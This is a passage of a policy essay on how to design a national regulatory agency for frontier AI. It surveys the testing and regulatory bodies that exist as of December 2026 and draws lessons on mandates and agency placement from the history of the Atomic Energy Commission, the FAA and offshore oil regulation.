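# Designing a national regulatory agency for frontier AI

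## What a national regulator for frontier AI is, and what exists in December 2026

A national regulator for frontier AI is a public agency with legal power over the companies that train the most capable AI models. It sets safety rules, checks whether the companies follow them and orders changes when they do not. Governments have long had agencies of this kind for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. As of December 2026, the European Union has a body with binding powers over frontier AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom have bodies that test models with the developers' consent. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws.

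### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, summarise a contract, plan a chemistry experiment and look for security holes in a bank's computers, so nobody can list its uses in advance the way a drug company names the disease a pill treats. The developer, the company that trains the model, runs a very large computation on specialised chips, adjusts the model's behaviour with further training, tests it, and often uses it internally well before the public sees it. Some developers then keep the model on their own servers and sell access, which lets them withdraw it later. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after which nobody can recall the copies.

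Few companies can afford to develop frontier AI. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of 29 September 2026, are a fair list of the American ones. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. (Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and some accounts list SpaceX instead of xAI because Elon Musk's SpaceX owns xAI.) The main foreign competitors are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. A frontier regulator would therefore oversee a handful of very rich companies, whereas a food regulator oversees many thousands of mostly small ones.

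The problem with leaving safety to developers is that a developer collects the gains from moving fast but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Developers do have real reasons to take care, since a harmful model drives away customers and brings lawsuits, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that one more month of testing would cost a developer $500 million in lost sales and remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The testing would prevent an expected loss of $1 billion, twice what it costs. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its own expected loss is only $100 million, a fifth of the cost of waiting, so it releases the model without the extra testing.

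In symbols, the developer waits only if *s × p × H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of the accident that testing would prevent, *H* is the damage, *s* is the share of the damage that the developer bears, and *c* is what the delay costs the developer. The public's calculation leaves out *s*, but its cost of delay is larger because users also lose a month of a useful product. If the delay costs everyone together $2 billion, the testing is not worth it for the public either, and an agency that insisted on it would do harm. The argument from externalities therefore gives a reason to expect too little caution where the possible damage is very large and the developer could never pay for it. It does not prove that more delay is always better, and it is little evidence of whether officials would judge the risk well.

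Competition widens the gap, because a developer that waits may lose customers to a rival that does not. Governments face similar pressure. President Donald Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown on the grounds that limits on AI could help China get ahead, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

### How an agency works

A legislature normally creates an agency by passing a statute that sets out the agency's purpose, the companies it covers and its powers over them. Legislators usually leave the technical detail to the agency. In the United States, the agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, responds to the main objections and issues a final rule, which binds companies much as a statute does.

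For example, a statute might let an agency set testing standards for large models, which its staff would write through the procedure just described. Inspectors would then read a developer's test records, question its engineers and perhaps run tests themselves. If they found that the developer had skipped a required test, the agency could order it to run the test or pay a fine. If the statute allowed it, the agency could also issue a stop order, which suspends the development, internal use or release of a model until the developer has fixed the problem.

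The developer can take the matter to court. Judges will ask whether the statute gave the agency this power, whether the agency followed the required procedure, and whether the evidence it had supports its reasons. In the United States, the wording of the statute has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. This makes frontier AI harder to regulate, because legislators cannot foresee the next version of the technology and a court may reject a power that Congress only implied.

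An executive order is a weaker foundation. A president can issue one to tell existing agencies how to use the powers they already have, but only Congress can give them new powers over private companies. The next president can also quickly revoke the order.

### Testing bodies and regulators

An AI regulator can legally compel developers to act. AI safety institutes, which people often confuse with regulators, test models, report what they find, and give advice that developers may ignore. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to check whether a developer faces legal consequences for refusing what the body asks.

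On 2 June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to AI models. Under the order, officials run classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The order includes a clause that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

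The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, concluded that developers could apparently release a model once the 30 days run out, even if the government has not finished or has found a problem they do not want to fix. It also expected them to hesitate, since releasing a model without the government's approval might bring legal and financial backlash.

A government body with no legal powers can still influence developers, because the government is a large customer and has many ways to make things difficult for a company. But this informal pressure gives the developer no published standard to measure itself against and no formal decision to appeal, whereas a regulator's order at least leaves a record that a judge can review. The public also cannot tell whether officials pressed hard, gave way or asked for something unrelated to safety.

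Testing bodies have some advantages over regulators. A government can create one in months without waiting for a legislature, and developers may show more to people who cannot punish them. A testing body also builds the technical skill that any later regulator would need. Its main weakness is that it cannot make a developer delay a launch when testers find a serious problem, which a regulator could do.

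### What exists in December 2026

The American testing body is CAISSI, a centre in the Commerce Department that was until recently called CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. CAISSI describes itself as a research unit that reports directly to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. It is the industry's main contact point for testing, and leading developers voluntarily let it evaluate their most capable models before release. Its teams cover, among other things, cyberattack skills, chemistry and biology, and the security of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The June order gave the National Security Agency, rather than CAISSI, the decision about which models count.

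The Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, sits above it politically, if not legally. Trump announced the Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Its name follows his executive order of 29 September, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term refers to AI in general, whether or not it exceeds human ability. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump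 unveils AI task force*). The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Super Intelligence Force's legal basis is thin. Press accounts of the launch trace it to Trump's post and mention no statute or executive order that created it, and Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). In the post, he tasked it with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The Force has 120 days, until February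 2027, to work out what the federal government's responsibility should be.

A coordinating committee can use only the powers its members already hold, though some of these are considerable. The FTC, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers and has done so over broken privacy promises. Whether this power also covers broken safety pledges is an open question.

The Force has so far worked through pledges. Trump called the September accord "self-policing" and "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the six companies accepted some, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor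 model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Outsiders can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, but they will learn much less about whether the auditor saw anything important.

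Binding American rules come from the states. California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier developers. The federal government may try to overturn such laws through a Justice Department task force. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force cannot cancel a state law itself, because the Commerce Department must first refer the law, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must agree. Congress could settle the matter and has several proposals, including a House draft that would give the Commerce Department's testing centre a basis in statute and suspend state laws on model development for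 three years.

Abroad, the UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models by agreement with developers and cannot order them to do anything. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and evaluate models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules for general-purpose models. China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models, with a grace period before fines begin.

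### What a designer has to decide

Whether a country should build a stronger agency than these depends on three questions. How does an agency change the way a technology develops, beyond stopping the occasional bad product? What did earlier agencies for nuclear power, drugs, aviation and biotechnology achieve, and what were the drawbacks? When can an agency influence the direction of competition between developers, if some of them have rivals abroad who are beyond its authority?

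The answers depend heavily on design. Someone drafting the statute, or judging another person's draft, meets the decisions in roughly this order:

1. What is the agency for, and should it promote the industry as well as regulate it?
2. Where in government does it sit, and who can overrule it?
3. Which developers and models does it cover, and what may it order them to do?
4. Must the developer show that a model is safe, or must the agency show that it is dangerous, and how long may the agency take?
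5. Who pays for the agency, who works there, and do its own staff or private assessors carry out the inspections?
6. When should it start, and how will it learn from accidents and near misses?
7. How can it keep developers in its own country from racing one another past the point of safety?
8. What can it usefully do while developers in other countries carry on?

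## Setting the mandate, and how a mandate shapes the technology

An agency's mandate is the part of its founding statute that states its purpose. Officials rely on it when two goals conflict and no rule covers the case, and judges read it when a company argues that the agency has exceeded its authority. The dual mandate, which legally requires one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety, has the worst reputation of any type. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear policy from 1947 until January 1975, had a dual mandate for twenty years. Its history is the fullest record of how such a mandate affects safety decisions and the technology itself.

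### One agency for promotion and safety

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a state monopoly. The five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) controlled the weapons programme and nearly everything else to do with atomic energy, and private companies could not use the technology commercially. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes Congress's decision to open the technology to business in 1954 mostly to foreign rivalry. Forecasters saw no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first, and one commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, encouraging civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

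The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) encouraged nuclear power mostly by trying to persuade reluctant utilities, which expected a reactor to cost more than a coal plant. It offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, pay fixed subsidies and waive the usual charge for using government-owned fuel for seven years. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, complained that progress was too slow and threatened to make the agency build plants itself. The safety staff wrote their first rules under this pressure. In 1955, AEC commissioner Willard Libby warned that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

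The first serious test came in January 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked for a permit to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The plant, later named Fermi, would stand on Lake Erie within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew far less about breeders than about water-cooled reactors, and the AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that they had too little information to be sure this one could run at that site without endangering the public. While the application was still open, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he intended to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. The commissioners granted the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". They refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence.

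Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". His position was defensible, since the utilities could not load fuel until they had answered the advisers' questions, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 after trade unions sued. But by the second stage of a two-stage decision, the company has spent its money and the agency has staked its reputation on the project. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the coolant and part of the Fermi reactor's fuel melted, without harm to the public. The builders had added the plate late, as a safety measure, so the accident is better evidence of how little anyone knew about the design when the commissioners voted than of the advisers having foreseen the fault.

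Walker and Wellock, who wrote as official historians of the AEC's successor, say AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. They do not describe the commissioners as careless. An official responsible for both construction and safety will tend to work on whatever is visibly late, which favors construction because prevented accidents leave no trace.

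The next conflict was over liability. Private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, and a General Electric executive told Congress that his company would stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois unless the government provided more coverage. The Joint Committee asked for an estimate of the worst case, and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740. WASH-740 assumed that everything meant to contain an accident at a reactor of 500 thermal megawatts failed. It estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, but described such an accident as extremely unlikely. Time magazine later judged that these figures had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument.

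Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August. It added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million from private insurers and capped liability at the total, which was 8 per cent of the worst-case property damage. In an accident on this scale, *s* in the previous section's formula, the share of the damage that a company bears, would have been less than one per cent, even counting its insurers' payments. So the AEC, in its promotional role, had backed a law that made companies less afraid of being sued, and safety depended more on the judgement of the AEC's own safety staff. The public did gain from the Act. Government cover gave victims money that a bankrupt utility could not have paid, and Senator Clinton Anderson used the bill to force reforms that the AEC disliked: a statutory footing for the safety advisers, publication of their reports, and a public hearing on every reactor.

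The AEC handled the follow-up to WASH-740 badly. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes an update that the Joint Committee requested in 1964. Reactors had grown larger, so the estimated harm from an accident was worse. One contractor, with little operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which allowed for two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another method produced a probability so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident. The regulatory staff reasonably considered the estimates useless, but the AEC then left the update unpublished and later turned down a senator who asked for it.

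A mandate also determines which harms an agency considers. In the late 1960s, environmentalists and members of Congress asked the AEC to stop nuclear plants from discharging hot water into rivers and lakes, where it could harm fish. The AEC replied that the 1954 Act covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. When several members of Congress introduced bills to widen the agency's authority, the AEC opposed them unless coal plants had to meet the same conditions, because cooling equipment would have put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. Any regulator might have read the statute narrowly, but one that didn't also promote nuclear power would have had less reason to oppose the extra authority.

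### How light water won

The AEC also influenced which types of reactor there were to regulate. A reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most designs need a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both but run on enriched uranium, which is expensive to make. Reactors moderated with graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) can run on natural uranium. According to Walker and Wellock, no design was clearly the most promising in 1955. Nuclear Engineering International notes that light-water reactors now dominate, although gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

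Pressurised-water reactors got their head start from submarines. Naval officer Hyman Rickover ran both the Navy's reactor programme and a matching branch of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and he chose pressurised water because it made a compact engine. Westinghouse built the reactor for the *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. After the government cancelled a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier, the AEC had Rickover's team and Westinghouse turn that work into a civilian plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. The AEC could supply the fuel because it already owned enrichment plants that the government had built to make bombs.

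The AEC's civilian subsidies were less one-sided. Its 1955 demonstration programme was meant to compare designs and included the Fermi breeder. In 1956 Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, both members of the Joint Committee, proposed that the government build six pilot plants, each of a different type, and Congress narrowly rejected the bill. But the utilities that went ahead without a subsidy chose light water, which the Navy had already paid to develop. From 1958 the American government also offered loans and fuel to European utilities that bought American reactors.

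Manufacturers then subsidized light-water reactors themselves. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on the sale but win a market. Westinghouse followed, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. By the time Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, so the country had committed to big light-water plants before anyone had run one. Meanwhile, the AEC shifted research money from the safety of light-water reactors to the breeder reactor, which it expected to replace them.

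The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this was a case of technological lock-in: an early design persisted because investment and learning had gathered around it, even though another might have been better. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cost of a reactor falls by a tenth every time the number built doubles:

*cost of the latest reactor = cost of the first × 0.9^k*

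Here *k* is the number of doublings. The first reactor of design A costs $100 million. Design B is better, and its first reactor would cost $90 million. If a navy has already paid for eight reactors of design A, which is three doublings, the eighth costs about $73 million. A utility choosing between the two at those prices buys design A, and its purchase makes A cheaper still. Design B would reach $73 million with its fourth reactor, but no single buyer has a reason to pay for the first three. Cowan added that uncertainty has a similar effect, since buyers prefer a design whose faults they already know. A licensing agency can add to this effect, because its staff will review a familiar design more quickly.

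The weak point in this argument is the claim that something better was available. Britain spent heavily on gas-cooled reactors, which should have shown whether they were better. In May 1965 Fred Lee, the minister of power, told the House of Commons that the country had "hit the jackpot" with its advanced gas-cooled reactor, the AGR. Twelve years later the economist David Henderson counted the AGR, along with the Concorde airliner, among "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". *When Missions Fail* (2023), an Oxford paper on British technology policy, takes that verdict as its starting point. The first AGR station Britain ordered, Dungeness B, did not produce power until 1983.

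Others dispute the learning curve, because American reactors became more expensive to build during the 1970s, when experience should have made them cheaper. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who criticised lock-in arguments in general, pointed out that an inferior outcome is only a mistake if somebody could have known better at the time and done something about it. *Water vs. Gas Cooled Reactors*, on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, observes that utilities chose reactors for their proven performance and construction schedules rather than their theoretical merit. This also fits Cowan's account, since a naval programme supplies proven performance.

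So the evidence does not establish that the worse reactor won. It is much stronger for the more modest claim that early public spending helped to decide which reactor won. Canada and Britain went the same way with different designs:

| Country | State body behind the design | What it had to build on | Civilian design | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AEC, with the Navy | Submarine reactors and enrichment plants | Light water | It became the world's standard design |
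| Britain | UK Atomic Energy Authority | Gas-cooled reactors that made plutonium for weapons | Gas-cooled, with graphite | Britain ordered a light-water plant, Sizewell B, in 1987 |
| Canada | Atomic Energy of Canada Limited | Wartime heavy-water research and no enrichment plant | Heavy water (CANDU) | Canada still relies on CANDU and has exported it, but began building a small light-water reactor in 2025 |

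Each country's experts recommended a reactor that resembled what they already knew how to build. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*, a series of blog posts, looks for the origins of the British choice in nuclear physics and nuclear weapons. *When Missions Fail* warns governments about "expert capture within the state", which means relying on advice from specialists whose own project is at stake.

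The comparison also gives less reason to blame the dual mandate for the choice of reactor design. Britain gave the licensing of civilian reactors to a separate inspectorate in 1960, after a fire at the Windscale plutonium works, and Canada had a separate control board from 1946. Each still ended up with the design its state laboratories favoured. Separating the safety regulator from the promoters protects safety decisions, but it doesn't stop a government from funding only one approach.

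### The cooling hearings and the split

A technical question finally made the AEC's two duties unworkable. Until the mid-1960s, its engineers assumed that the thick building around a reactor would hold in the radioactivity even if the core melted. In 1966 they realised that the core of one of the new, larger reactors might melt through the building. Public safety then depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. Nobody had tested one at full scale, and the test reactor in Idaho that would help settle whether they worked was years late, partly because money had been diverted to the breeder.

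In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments. They heated a model core 9 inches long (a real one was 144 inches), let the coolant escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 per cent of the water ran out through the original break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result suggested, but did not prove, that emergency cooling could fail in a real one. The AEC tried to keep the result secret, even from the Joint Committee, while it drafted interim rules that would make some plants run at lower power. News got out, and the AEC agreed to hold public hearings, hoping to settle the question for every plant at once.

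The hearings began in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The AEC's opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, the main group of critics, had expected no sympathy from inside the nuclear establishment. In testimony reproduced in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), he said he was astonished by how many people at the AEC's laboratories held similar views. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one, so the AEC's engineering judgement had been roughly defensible. The agency lost the public's trust mainly because it had concealed its own experts' doubts.

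The AEC had already tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. It put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved the regulatory staff to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners still oversaw both. By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs. Critics wanted stricter regulation, while President Richard Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. Congress gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with about 2,000 of the AEC's 8,300 employees, and sent research and promotion to an energy agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how the NRC and the Department of Energy both survived attempts to dismantle them in the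 early 1980s.

The split removed the officials who could overrule a safety decision for the sake of the reactor programme. The staff, licensing procedures and queue of applications stayed much the same. Four years later, in March 1979, half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the accident saw evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, and an NRC commissioner told it that the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry. The President's Commission also found that the NRC could label a safety problem that affected several plants "generic" and then license each plant without solving it. Later critics made the opposite complaint, that the NRC licensed too little and too slowly.

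### Aviation and offshore oil

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had both duties from its founding in 1958. On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. In February, FAA staff had suggested that the agency consider recertifying the fast-growing airline, but the FAA stepped up its inspections instead. Accident investigators faulted the FAA for never requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of cargo hold where the fire started, which they had recommended after a fire in 1988.

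Congress took the promotion of air commerce out of the FAA's duties that October, but compared with the AEC's breakup, this was mostly a change of wording. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they were addressing a public perception of conflict and did not mean to change the agency's organisation or functions. The FAA later required fire protection in cargo holds, though probably more because of the crash than because of the new wording. The statute still requires the administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and manufacturers' employees continued to do much of the work of certifying aircraft, including the Boeing 737 MAX.

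The Minerals Management Service, a bureau of the Interior Department, also had a conflict between regulating the oil industry and raising revenue from it. From 1982 it leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the government's royalties, worth billions of dollars a year. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The bureau had let BP drill the well without a detailed environmental review. The presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the bureau, and that its inspectors lacked the training and resources to judge deepwater drilling.

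Within a month of the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the bureau split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and royalties, so that no single director answered for both income and safety. However, the leasing and safety bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary, and the split added no engineers. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

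These cases cannot isolate the effect of a split, because each split followed a crisis that also brought new rules, new leaders or more money. They suggest that separation helps most when it removes a particular person or budget that has been overriding safety decisions, as it did with the AEC and the Minerals Management Service, and that it helps little when the main problem is that the regulator lacks skilled staff or is unwilling to confront the industry.

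### Whether to have a dedicated agency at all

All of this assumes that a technology should have its own agency. The Spectator's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) argues against this, citing the history of electricity. Electricity can kill, but industrial countries regulated its uses rather than setting up a Department of Electricity to write one code for everything with a motor or a battery. Building codes cover household wiring, and product safety rules cover toasters. A single department would have had to understand aeroplanes, telephones and toys, and would have failed because of the complexity. The article cites the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning, and reports that many energy analysts blame the slowdown in building American reactors on the concentration of authority in that commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

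Existing regulators should oversee most uses of AI in their own sectors. A hospital regulator understands the consequences of a wrong diagnosis, and a labour regulator understands discrimination in hiring. An agency responsible for every use would duplicate their work and do it worse. Every industry that uses AI would also have a reason to lobby the agency.

The argument is weaker against an agency that covers only frontier development. A toaster factory can make a toaster safe without help from the power station, but a bank that rents a frontier model cannot see its training data, retrain it or stop the developer from using a more capable version internally. If a model can help someone attack computer networks, that ability exists before any customer uses it, and the developer is best placed to find and limit it. Frontier development is also a single activity in a handful of companies, so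 an agency can oversee it without becoming an expert on the products built with the models.

Electricity was less decentralised than the objection suggests. American states began setting up commissions to regulate power companies in 1907, and the federal government created the Federal Power Commission in 1920, though these bodies dealt mainly with prices and dams rather than safety in the home. Most American building codes also take their wiring rules from one document, the National Electrical Code, which private experts first published in 1897. Lawmakers thus treated the concentrated part of the industry, the power companies, differently from electrical appliances.

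The disagreement is about where the danger arises. The Spectator dismisses fears of a malevolent superintelligence as closer to science fiction than science, though it concedes that it would be proved wrong if they came true. People who expect only ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice or unfair lending, have little need for a frontier agency, but those who see even a modest chance of very large harm from the model itself do need one. The case for an agency would weaken if thousands of companies could afford to train models with dangerous capabilities, because regulators would no longer have a single place to intervene.

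### Writing the mandate for AI

The history supports a mandate limited to safety, but an agency with no duty to promote the industry still has to weigh the burdens its rules impose. Otherwise it would insist on delays that do the public more harm than they prevent, as the extra month of testing could in the earlier example. Officials with a duty to weigh these burdens succeed by preventing harm without imposing large ones, and a product launch does not count as a success for them, as it would if they had a duty to promote the industry.

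The statute could direct the agency to reduce the risk of severe harm from the development, internal use and release of frontier models, and to choose the measure that costs the public least when several would reduce the risk equally. The statute needs to define "severe harm", or a court will. The Atomic Energy Commission's trouble over hot water discharged from nuclear plants suggests adding a procedure for including new kinds of harm, since the first draft of any AI statute will miss some. The statute could also usefully require the agency to report on whether its rules disadvantage new companies or unfamiliar designs.

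*AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, The National Interest, 2025) defends dual mandates. It credits the 1954 Act with helping America to lead in nuclear technology safely, and calls for a central federal regime for AI that also encourages commercial development. The 1974 split weakens this argument. Congress kept a central federal regulator but took promotion away from it, so a government can have uniform national rules without making the regulator promote the industry.

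Another defence of the dual mandate draws on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both spreads peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. *Can a dual mandate be a model* (Law and Ho, 2023) considers what this example can teach those who want to govern AI globally. An international agency can offer governments technical help in return for accepting inspectors. A national agency has less need of such an inducement because it can order a company to let inspectors in.

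The most practical objection to separation is that a purely regulatory agency may struggle to recruit good staff. After the Fermi dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that good engineers would take purely regulatory jobs. An AI agency would have the same difficulty competing with developers for researchers. But it can offer interesting work without a promotional duty, for example by running its own research on how to test models, as CAISSI already does.

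The nuclear comparison also has limits. Röhrlich notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that critics of the analogy point out that states held most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, while companies drive AI. An AI agency would own neither the materials nor the laboratories, and could not pick a winning design as Rickover's programme did. It would influence the technology mostly through its tests. If officials judged a model's safety by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering, developers would have an incentive to keep that reasoning readable, which is useful. But if the standard assumed that every model worked this way, a safer design that worked differently might have no way to pass. An agency can reduce this risk by specifying the result developers must demonstrate and accepting more than one way to demonstrate it. Defence contracts and subsidised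 computing power could affect the technology more than tests do, but other departments will usually make those decisions.

The ministry that houses the agency therefore matters as well as the agency's own clause. CAISSI is in the Commerce Department, whose central task is economic growth, and the House draft would keep it there permanently. When the department renamed the centre CAISI in June 2025, it also gave it the job of resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That is promotion, even without a subsidy. It does little damage while CAISSI only tests models by agreement. If CAISSI gained the power to stop a release, the people deciding whether an American product was too dangerous to sell would report to the secretary responsible for American exports.

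Europe has milder versions of the problem. The EU AI Office can help enforce binding rules, but the European Commission also gave it units for AI innovation and robotics research when it set up the office in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a department that wants to attract AI investment, and British law requires many regulators to consider economic growth when they use their powers. A duty to consider growth is weaker than a duty to promote an industry, and a legislature can limit the damage further by stating that safety comes first when it conflicts with growth. If the testers have to be placed in a commerce ministry, the statute should at least give them their own budget line and let them publish their findings without the minister's approval.

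An outsider can look for signs that the mandate is conflicted well before an accident:

- Ministers or agency officials announce a model's launch date while the agency is still reviewing it.
- The agency reports how many models it cleared and how fast, but not what problems it found or whether developers fixed them.
- Reports from advisers or testers reach the legislature late, or only in summary.
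- The agency defers the same safety question in one approval after another.
- Money for safety testing moves to computing subsidies or export promotion.
- The agency opposes a bill that would widen its authority, and gives competitiveness as the reason.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. A conditional approval, for example, may be sensible when evidence is scarce and the developer can still withdraw the model. Several together are harder to excuse, especially if the agency has never delayed a launch the government wanted.

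## Placing the agency in government and deciding who can overrule it

A mandate limited to safety does little good if someone can dismiss the officials who act on it. A frontier AI agency could take one of four forms, which differ mainly in who holds that power. An independent commission, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is run by several members with fixed terms. An office inside a ministry answers to a minister, as CAISSI does to the commerce secretary. A White House body, such as the Super Intelligence Force, answers to the president alone. A self-regulatory organisation, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for stockbrokers, is a private body funded by its industry and supervised by a public agency.

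| Form | Who appoints its leaders | Who can dismiss them | Who pays | Who can reverse a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commission (NRC) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Since June 2026, probably the president at will | Mostly licence holders, through fees | The courts; the White House can also hold up rules |
| Office in a ministry (CAISSI) | The minister | The minister or the president | The legislature, through the ministry's budget | The minister |
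| White House body (SI Force) | The president | The president | The departments whose officials sit on it | The president |
| Self-regulatory organisation (FINRA) | Member firms elect some governors and the board picks the rest | The board, or the public supervisor for cause | The industry | The public supervisor, then the courts |

Some political control is desirable. A stop order could cost a developer billions of dollars and deprive the public of a useful product, and voters should be able to hold somebody responsible for a bad order. The danger is that a politician could reverse a safety decision quickly, privately and for reasons unrelated to safety. That can hurt developers as well as the public, since an official with that power could block a critic's model as easily as approve a friend's.

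### Dismissing commissioners under US law

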